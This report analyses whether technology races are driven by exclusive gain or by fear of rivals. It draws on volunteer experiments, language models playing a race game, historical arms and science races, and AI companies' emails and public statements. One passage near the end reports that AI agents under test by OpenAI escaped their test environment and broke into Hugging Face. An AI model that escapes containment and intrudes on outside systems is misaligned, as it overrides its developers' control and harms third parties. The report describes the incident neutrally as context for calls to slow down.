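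Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behavior in the race. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and those who preferred riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

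Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing the first results. People in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than people in the other two groups. But they were recruited later and had a different mix of nationalities, and the gap in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for such characteristics.

Those regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They were exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han chose them after their original predictions had failed. In the clearest pattern, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This may reflect imitation, retaliation or an effort to keep up, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's.

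The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was further ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first move, and not significant when it didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who often choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from their existing tendency to choose Unsafe.

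### What the players had to fear

A player who lost this race kept its earnings from each round, faced no risk of a setback and missed only the prize, so losing did it no harm. The "fear of falling behind" that Fernández Domingos and Han describe is therefore fear of missing an exclusive gain, which this report counts as part of the gain motive.

The players did have exposure. If each player had to choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race, their average payoffs would be:

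| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Temptation (T − R) | Exposure (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 50.4 | 55.8 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | −10.4 | 21.8 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | −46.8 | 1.4 |

With a 10% maximum, two Unsafe players would do better than two Safe ones, so they would have no reason to agree on restraint. With a 60% or 90% maximum, the game would be a stag hunt, and at 90% a player would have almost no reason to match an Unsafe rival.

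But the real players could change their choice every round, which made Unsafe tempting again. A player who chose Unsafe once in a nine-round race and Safe in the other eight would win by half a step against a rival who always chose Safe. That player could expect about 103 units if the maximum risk was 60% and 99 if it was 90%, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. A higher maximum risk hardly reduces the reward for such a small lead, which may be one reason the maximum risk made so little difference to behavior.

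Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. In their main version, when the maximum was 10%, the most common strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60%, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. This implies that people would almost always choose Unsafe in the first two cases and almost never in the third, but the volunteers did not switch in this way. The model came closer to their behavior only when better-paid strategies had a weak advantage and players often tried something else at random.

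### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race under the same rules. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. It was 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, close to the human average of 56%, and ranged from 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. Most models repeated a few patterns of play, whereas the human players as a group showed every pattern that Pham and colleagues identified.

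The models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position unless its instructions specified an attitude to risk. A sentence about the executive's attitude could change a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, while the human players' attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to their choices.

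It is doubtful whether such play reveals a motive. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the same game came with a different story or different labels for the two options. The other models may have understood the game better, but plausible moves alone don't show that they did.

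### Games in which losing hurts

A game that tests the fear motive has to leave the loser worse off than if nobody had played. One could adapt the AI race by cutting the prize from 100 units to 50 and making the loser pay 50. Ignoring setbacks, the difference between winning and losing would still be 100 units, but half of it would be the loss players fear. Since players might race equally hard in both versions, they would also need a chance to call the race off.

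In a pre-emptive strike game, fear is the only selfish reason to attack. Two players start with $10 each, and either can pay $1 to destroy $8 of the other's money and remove the other's ability to strike. A player ends up with $10 if nobody strikes, $9 if they strike a peaceful rival and $2 if they hold back and the rival strikes. If both try to strike, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect $5.50 on average. The game is a stag hunt in which even a successful attacker loses money. A player can expect to end up with more by striking only if they think there is more than about a 22% chance that the other will try to strike.

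People might still attack out of spite or curiosity, so the experiment needs a second version in which only one player can attack. That player has nothing to fear, so any attacks must have another cause. If attacks are much more common when both players can attack, the difference measures fear.

In an attack-defense game, one player fights for gain and the other fights to avoid loss. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have $10 and secretly decide how much to spend on fighting. If the attacker spends more, it takes whatever the defender has left; otherwise both keep what they have not spent. Comparing their spending does not alone show which motive is stronger, because the players also face different tasks. An attacker can safely spend nothing, while a defender who does so may lose everything, and each dollar the defender spends leaves less to steal. Heavier spending on defense could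 therefore be sensible strategy rather than a stronger emotional response to loss. Offering a verified mutual halt would separate the two roles more clearly, because the defender should accept it and an attacker that expected to make money from fighting should refuse.

### From volunteers to companies and states

The volunteers played for small stakes. The prize in the AI race was £2, and players in one of Gächter and colleagues' games earned $3.13 on average. Gächter and colleagues cite research suggesting that higher stakes do not change behavior much in related games about trust and shared projects. But those higher stakes were still payments to volunteers, so the research does not show how a company would act if it could go bankrupt, or a government if it could lose a war.

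Companies and states also decide differently from a volunteer who has a few minutes and an anonymous partner. They have advisers and rules, can negotiate, and expect to meet the same rivals again. This could make cooperation easier, because they can reward restraint and punish cheating, or harder, because a leader who trusts a rival may have to answer to a board or voters. Gächter and colleagues expect that larger gains from cooperation will also help people start cooperating in repeated games, and that a greater temptation to defect will make it harder for them to continue.

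We can therefore learn little about AI developers from the exact rates of cooperation. It is more useful to know that people can behave in a certain way, even in simple conditions. Volunteers with no rival to fear and only £2 to win chose the Unsafe option more than half the time, so risky racing by a company is not by itself evidence that the company is afraid. The weak effect of exposure in one-off games also does not show that a state would ignore the danger of standing aside. A government that expects a rival to break an agreement may refuse to sign it even if being cheated would do little harm, and may need evidence about the rival's conduct more than compensation.

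## What past technology races show

Some past races between governments allow a rough test, because one motive weakened while the race was still under way. The test is rough because nobody can rerun these races with different payoffs, as experimenters can with volunteers. A developer that races only from fear should stop when it learns that its rival has dropped out, while one that races only for gain should lose interest when the winner can no longer keep the prize.

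### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The United States began research on an atomic bomb in 1939 because it feared that Germany would build one first. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes how this fear gave the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, an urgency that no other wartime project matched. Many of the project's leading scientists had fled Europe and believed that Hitler would use such a weapon to enslave the world.

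Germany, the Allies' rival in the race for an atomic bomb, had barely started. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022) reports that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), they seem to have made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, and the Americans did not accept what they did hear.

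In November 1944, the Alsos Mission, an American intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found proof in German papers in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's history of the mission quotes its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence." The United States carried out its first atomic test eight months after the discovery.

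The United States kept building after this point, although a project driven purely by fear of a German bomb should have stopped. Stan Norris, a biographer of the project's director, General Leslie Groves, posted monthly spending figures from the official history in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The project had cost about $1.23 billion by the end of November 1944, and it cost another $485 million by the end of July 1945. Average monthly spending fell from $86 million between August and November to $59 million between January and July. But the workforce had already peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, after most of the construction was over, so the drop in spending is weak evidence of a change in motive.

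Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, left the project after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that the news took away his whole reason for being there. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Colleagues who had shared his fear of a German bomb most often said they stayed to find out whether the weapon would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers.

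Rotblat's account of his departure may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that officials pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and a dispute over French scientists had given the head of the British team a reason to remove anyone who was not British. His colleagues' decision to stay is also hard to interpret. Norris notes that Groves tried to limit news of the German failure so that the scientists would keep working, so some may have feared a German bomb for months after Groves had stopped fearing one.

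The project continued partly because the government had wanted the bomb for more than deterrence from early on. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that the bomb might decide the war and that it would be very serious if the enemy got it first. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb and favored a Japanese fleet in the Pacific. Makhijani found no sign of similar plans for Germany. Japan had no serious bomb program, so using the bomb against it would not answer a nuclear threat, but it would bring the gain of an earlier victory. Fear still influenced the choice of target, because the committee thought Germany would be more likely than Japan to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

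The Soviet Union may also have replaced Germany as the rival. Forty-one years later, Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The story depends on his memory, and Wellerstein finds it plausible but a little too perfect. Rotblat also stayed on the project for another eight months after the dinner.

Makhijani puts most weight on momentum. Officials had diverted huge resources to a secret project and would have to explain themselves if it produced nothing, so they had a personal reason to finish the bomb, whatever its value to the country. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the country's war mobilization, gave Roosevelt a similar warning.

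Momentum can also be sensible, because a gain too small to justify starting a race can still justify finishing it. Suppose ending the war sooner was worth $1 billion to the government. That would not have justified starting a project that cost $1.7 billion, but by November 1944 it would have justified spending the remaining $485 million.

The scientists' fear was sincere. In 1943 Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate on the project, wanted Groves to warn Americans that they might face an atomic attack. But by the time the threat disappeared, the government had other reasons to continue. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that the aim shifted gradually from deterring Germany to striking first.

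### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach another continent within about half an hour. They feared that it would use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Reeves recalls in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that soon after Kennedy took office, a newspaper headline announced that a defense study had found no evidence of a gap. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that there was no gap came from a satellite mission in late 1961.

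Belfield and Ruhl take their figures from Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser, who wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961 and the United States had about 40. Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia, cites an estimate of no more than 25 Soviet missiles, which would still have left the United States ahead.

The American build-up continued anyway. Kennedy supported Minuteman, a new American ICBM, according to the National Park Service's history of the program. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, argued that the planned force was too large because planners had relied on an exaggerated estimate of Soviet strength. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that his argument had limited effect. Gresham writes that the commander of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would operate the missiles, pressed for some 10,000 Minutemen, ten times as many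 as the country eventually built.

A government can fear a rival even when it is ahead, because missiles take years to build and it has to guess what the rival will have by then. Kennedy's words suggest that he feared losing an advantage. After an official had publicly described American superiority, Kennedy said he would do whatever was needed "to protect our lead", according to Reeves. The United States now had an exclusive advantage to defend, like the market leader that wanted a halt to preserve its position.

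Domestic politics is a competing explanation. Kennedy had promised voters more missiles, and the Air Force stood to gain from a large force. According to Gresham, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to match the Soviet Union. If matching had been the main aim, the huge drop in the estimate of Soviet strength should have led to a much smaller program. The final force was a tenth of what Strategic Air Command wanted, but that does not show how much smaller it would have been without pressure from the Air Force and Kennedy's campaign.

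Kaysen also asked whether the American force might encourage a Soviet build-up, as the security dilemma would predict. If it did, the United States would have helped create the threat it had only imagined in the 1950s.

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap as examples of mistaken sprints, in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly believes that a rival is close behind or ahead. They still think the scientists who called for an atomic bomb in 1942 were right to do so, given how little those scientists knew about the German program. But the mistaken sprint for the bomb took 0.4% of American economic output in 1944, and the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets.

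Belfield and Ruhl recommend better intelligence and more attention to dissenters, such as the Army and Navy officers who had doubted the missile gap. This could prevent a race if the information arrives early enough. In both of their examples, though, the government received accurate intelligence with much of the work still to be done, and it carried on. Correcting a mistaken fear is probably more useful before a program has a budget, a workforce and a new purpose. Belfield and Ruhl add that mistakes may be especially common with AI, because software is harder to inspect than missiles and a country can easily fake its progress.

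### The hydrogen bomb

American fears were growing when the government considered whether to build the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years before American experts had thought likely, as Houghton notes in a dissertation on atomic intelligence. York (1975) recalls other recent shocks in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, including a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist advance in China. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, asked whether to develop the "Super", a much more powerful bomb. In its memorandum, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission estimated that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

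The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met on October 29 and 30 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Oppenheimer (1949) and five others wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage, and that once scientists had worked out how to ignite the bomb, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb an evil weapon in a separate statement. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

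The committee accepted that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway, but argued that an American program would not deter the Soviet one and that the United States could already retaliate with a large stock of atomic bombs. On this view, a Soviet hydrogen bomb would leave the United States only slightly worse off, an American one would add little, and both would increase the danger to everyone. The advisers did not change their minds in the five weeks they had to reconsider.

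President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950. According to a well-known account of the meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice. In public, he spoke of his duty to defend the country against any aggressor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had told him that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. These reasons reflect fear of a rival, although York writes that Truman also relied on his own political judgment.

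Truman's question did not address whether an American hydrogen bomb would protect the country better than the weapons it already had. The advisers thought atomic bombs would be enough to deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs thought a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would also damage American morale, which could happen even if the Soviet Union never used it.

York used the dates of later tests to judge the committee's advice. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller design in August 1953 and a full-scale one in November 1955. York argues that the United States could have held back without much risk, because it would have had time to respond to the first Soviet test. Truman could not have known this in 1950, especially so soon after experts had misjudged the timing of the Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years.

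Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have tested Soviet motives, but the United States never proposed it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later said that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, a pledge would have failed even if Stalin was racing mainly from fear. The physicist Edward Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that scientists could delay the hydrogen bomb by a few years but not prevent it. People who believe the bomb can't be prevented will give little weight to the benefits of a world without it.

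### The Soviet biological weapons program

On November 25, 1969, the United States announced that it would end its offensive biological weapons program, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. It could give up these weapons because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb, that atomic bombs were enough to deter its use. A Soviet government that had armed only to match the American program should then have had less reason to continue.

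Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), Soviet and American negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes how the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its own program at the same time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on the weapons under civilian cover.

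The government behind the expansion seems to have been in a prisoner's dilemma, tempted by the advantage it could gain over an unarmed rival. It could race in secret because the treaty had no inspections.

But Soviet leaders may not have believed that their rival was unarmed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, two specialists in biological weapons, suggest in their history of the program that American intelligence helped cause its expansion. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that American operatives spread false stories that convinced Soviet leaders the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The Soviet Union seems to have increased its anthrax production at least partly for this reason. If the leaders were playing a stag hunt, this false belief was enough to make them race.

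Soviet public statements are little help in choosing between these explanations. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), Leitenberg described a long Soviet campaign, begun in 1949, to accuse the United States of using biological weapons. All the accusations were invented. Private evidence is scarce. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in the civilian part of the program, and the National Defense University notes that even the managers of that part were not cleared to know how the top leadership made its decisions.

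Fear alone seems unlikely to explain a program of this size. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, so it could have deterred a biological attack without biological ones. But governments do not always reason this way. Truman, for example, was not content to rely on atomic bombs to counter a hydrogen bomb. The lack of inspections made matters worse with either motive. Inspectors in the Soviet Union might have exposed the cheating, and inspectors in the United States might have disproved the false stories.

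### Who would own the human genome

The race to sequence the human genome involved exclusive gains because the two contestants had opposite rules about ownership. In 1996 the leaders of the public Human Genome Project agreed to release new DNA sequences within 24 hours. Celera, their private competitor, restricted redistribution of its data by contract and required licenses for commercial use, as Written Description's *Heidi Williams* (2011) explains. Celera could use the public data, but anyone could use a gene freely once the public project had sequenced it, so each public release reduced what Celera could control exclusively.

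Celera entered the race even though its exclusive rights to any gene would be brief. The public project responded by bringing its target date forward by two years, although it planned to give the sequence away. Its scientists may have wanted the credit for finishing first, a gain that others cannot share equally. They may also have feared private ownership. A Celera victory would have left them better off than having no sequence at all, since they could at least have bought access. But they had expected a free sequence by 2005, and a genome under commercial license would have been worse than that. Whether their motive counts as fear therefore depends on what one thinks would have happened if Celera had stayed out.

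In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams found, across a range of methods, that Celera's rights to the genes it had sequenced first reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Those rights lasted for up to two years. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that were always in the public domain. Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so she also followed the same genes before and after the rights ended.

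This estimate does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that were free to use, but without the company, some of the genes it held might have gone unsequenced for longer. If Celera's challenge made the whole sequence available two years early, that benefit must be weighed against the research lost on those genes. By speeding up, the public project both delivered the sequence sooner and shortened Celera's control over its genes.

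### When second place is still worth having

Drug companies seem ideal for testing patent race theory. *Racing to invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal data from ten major drug firms, broken down by research program, to check whether a firm spent more on a line of research when its rivals did.

Cockburn and Henderson found little sign of racing. Companies often invested in the same area at the same time, but mostly because new science had made that area promising for all of them. Once they took such common causes into account, a firm's spending was only weakly related to its rivals'. A firm's research was also more productive when its rivals were doing well, which suggests that companies learned from one another.

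One likely reason is that the prize was less exclusive than in the theory. Several companies can patent different drugs for the same disease, so a firm that comes second may still have a good business. Four drug companies helped pay for the study, though, and drug companies would probably prefer to hear that their research is not wasteful. The study also covered ten large firms, which may behave differently from small ones that depend on a single drug. Still, data on individual research programs are much better for detecting racing than total budgets, which can rise together for many reasons.

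Academic scientists compete for credit, which is harder to share than a market. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists completed their structures faster and at lower quality.

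Important proteins might also be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first. The link between a protein's importance and poor quality was weaker among them, as one would expect if racing was the cause. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, takes this as evidence that competition for prestige need not lead to rushed work if institutions change what they reward. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

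The penalty for losing a scientific race was smaller than scientists believed. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein used the archive to identify teams that had worked on the same protein at the same time, and compared the winners with the losers. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though they were 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Winners got more attention, but losers still received a substantial share of it.

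Underestimating the value of second place can make a race for gain more intense, just as a false belief about a rival can start a race from fear. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 to each of two teams and coming second is worth 80. In the simple contest at the start of this report, each team would spend a quarter of the difference, or 5, and end up with 85 on average. If both wrongly think that second place is worth only 40, they spend 15 each and end up with 75 on average. Telling them the true value of second place would leave both better off, even without an agreement between them.

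### What historical cases can prove

Famous races are a biased sample. Suppose that fear of a rival starts 100 weapons projects, and that 80 of them stop when the rival drops out. If historians write about all 20 that continue but only 8 of the 80 that stop, readers will know of 28 projects, 71% of which continued after the rival dropped out, compared with 20% of all 100. Germany's decision not to build a bomb would probably be little known if the United States had not built one.

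Written records can be biased because officials write down reasons that they can defend. When Groves handed over the bomb program in November 1946, he wrote to warn his civilian successor about workers of doubtful loyalty whom he had cleared himself. Wellerstein reads the letter as Groves's attempt to protect himself from blame. Memories also change. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that the committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb could not have been permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces the exchange in which questioners then reminded him that he had signed a statement saying no one should ever produce it. Minutes from before an event and figures for actual spending are more reliable than later explanations.

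Even a reliable record may fit both motives. Suppose a project with a strong gain motive has a 90% chance of continuing after its rival drops out, and one begun purely from fear has a 70% chance because of momentum. A historian who first considers the two motives equally likely, and then learns that the project continued, should raise the probability of a gain motive only from 50% to 56%.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. The Manhattan Project disproves the claim that a race begun from fear must end when the threat does, and the American decision of 1969 disproves the claim that a great power never gives up a weapon before its rival. But we can't infer from either case how often such things happen. The studies of drugs and proteins are better evidence of frequency because they cover many projects, including forgotten ones, but the losers in those races risked only money and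 reputation.

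## What AI companies say and do

Lawsuits have revealed emails that the leaders of AI companies wrote to one another before their companies were worth much. The emails weren't meant for voters or shareholders, but the writers often wanted something from the recipient. The evidence from 2026 consists mainly of public appeals to slow down, which require little sacrifice, and of decisions about products, contracts and ownership, which can be very expensive.

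### OpenAI's founders and Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, in which Altman proposed a nonprofit that would make the technology belong to the world and pay its staff as a startup might. OpenAI launched that December.

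Altman wanted his own side to win rather than Google, but he didn't say whether a Google victory would be worse than no AI at all. Musk was clearer about DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought. "If they win, it will be really bad news," he wrote in 2016, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. That ranks a rival's victory (L) below no AI at all (N), which is the fear motive. Altman wanted Musk's support, so he had a reason to mention whatever might persuade Musk. Founding a nonprofit is better evidence of fear than either message, because the founders gave up much of the profit they could have made by winning.

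Competing with Google soon required money that a nonprofit could hardly raise. In June 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever reported that researchers could now run a single experiment on hundreds of chips, so a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before to compete. A month later he wanted OpenAI to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage" and estimated that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost less than $10 billion. Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and suggested they were another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed that OpenAI should add a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually become a government project. OpenAI (2024) published these messages to show that Musk, who was suing it over its change of structure, had once wanted a for-profit company himself.

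A developer that enters the race because it fears a rival may need investors to keep up, and investors want profits. The company can make each decision sincerely and still acquire a profit motive it lacked at the start, much as the Manhattan Project acquired new purposes once Germany was no longer a rival.

The founders also came to fear one another. In September 2017, during negotiations over the new company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but they objected that the proposed structure would let Musk do the same. Beating Google would not have removed this fear, because they feared absolute control by any one person.

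In the same email, the two admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. Brockman was blunter in his private journal that month, writing, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the founders' ability to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion.

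Brockman had no reason to make himself look greedy in a private journal, so the entry is strong evidence that he wanted the money, but weak evidence that he wanted nothing else. Each side in the lawsuit also chose which documents to publicize. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to see the journal, and OpenAI wanted the public to see Musk's demands for control. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports the verdict, but a verdict on Musk's claims does not establish which motive was stronger.

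### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, warns more often than most of its rivals that AI could be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for building AI anyway. He says that if Anthropic and others like it held back, humanity would miss benefits such as cures for major diseases, or AI would end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also hopes that a careful, profitable company will lead others to compete on safety.

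Cures help people no matter who develops them, so they don't explain why Anthropic should be the one to build AI. Anthropic has stressed "the need for democracies to keep the lead", which reflects a fear of authoritarian powers. But this fear explains only why some company in a democracy should be ahead. Other American companies are about level with Anthropic and ahead of the Chinese ones, so the United States would probably keep its lead if Anthropic dropped out.

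Anthropic can cite fear of rivals to justify its place in the race only if it believes that other American companies would handle AI worse, or that its presence makes them more careful. Either belief could be true. But to influence other companies, Anthropic has to earn enough to stay near the front, so a company that held the second belief would make many of the same decisions as one that only wanted profit.

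Every company founded out of distrust of the existing ones also adds a competitor. Suppose two developers race with a W of 50 and an L of −50, so each expects −25. The founders of a third company fear both of them equally and would lose 50 by staying out. Joining reduces their expected loss to about 39, by the formula for three rivals, (W + 8L)/9. They are right to join, but the first two developers now also expect to lose about 39 instead of 25. The new company can make up for this only if it is much safer than the others or makes them safer.

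### Microsoft's fear for its products

Microsoft executives were worried about Google in 2019. In June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratory competed at "game-playing" stunts. He became "very, very worried" when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

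Microsoft took about six months to train its own version of BERT, a Google language model, even though it already had the template. Google had been using BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into its products and move on to larger ones. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by ten percentage points, and Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good". Nadella forwarded a message describing Google's lead to Microsoft's chief financial officer to explain why he wanted "to do this". Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month.

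By this report's definitions, Microsoft's worry was partly fear and partly desire for gain. Microsoft already sold email and search services that competed with Google's. If better AI let Google take those customers, Microsoft would be worse off than if nobody had built that AI. If Google's lead only kept Microsoft out of a new market, Microsoft would miss a chance to gain but be no worse off than if nobody had built it (L = N).

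Suppose leading in AI would raise Microsoft's profits by 40 and a Google lead would lower them by 20. Racing against Google would then be worth (40 − 60)/4, or −5, and Microsoft would prefer a verified mutual halt. But it would want the halt in order to protect profits it can keep for itself, like the monopolist who bought a patent and left it unused. Much of Scott's email remains redacted, but the public parts discuss Google's better technology and products and mention no harm to anyone except Microsoft.

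Technology executives have since described heavy spending as the safer choice. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was far greater than the risk of overinvesting. He was comparing racing with standing aside, so his remark describes exposure rather than the fear motive. He added that Google could find other uses for any surplus infrastructure, which is a reason to build even without a rival. Suppose a company would miss $6 billion in profit by not building a data center that its customers turn out to need, but would lose only $2 billion by building one they don't need, because it could reuse most of the equipment. It should build if it sees more than a 25% chance that they will need it, whatever its competitors do.

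### Who would slow down alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. This is an argument about the risk of pausing alone, and a company could make it whether it wants exclusive gains or fears a rival.

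In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that may soon do most AI research. They warned that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories included company leaders as well as other employees, among them Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government became involved.

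That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its work on its most advanced models. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Three days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model.

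Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would act alone and give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

| | Steps taken or promised alone | Steps that need rivals or governments |
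|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July statement | None | An international effort to develop ways of slowing down |
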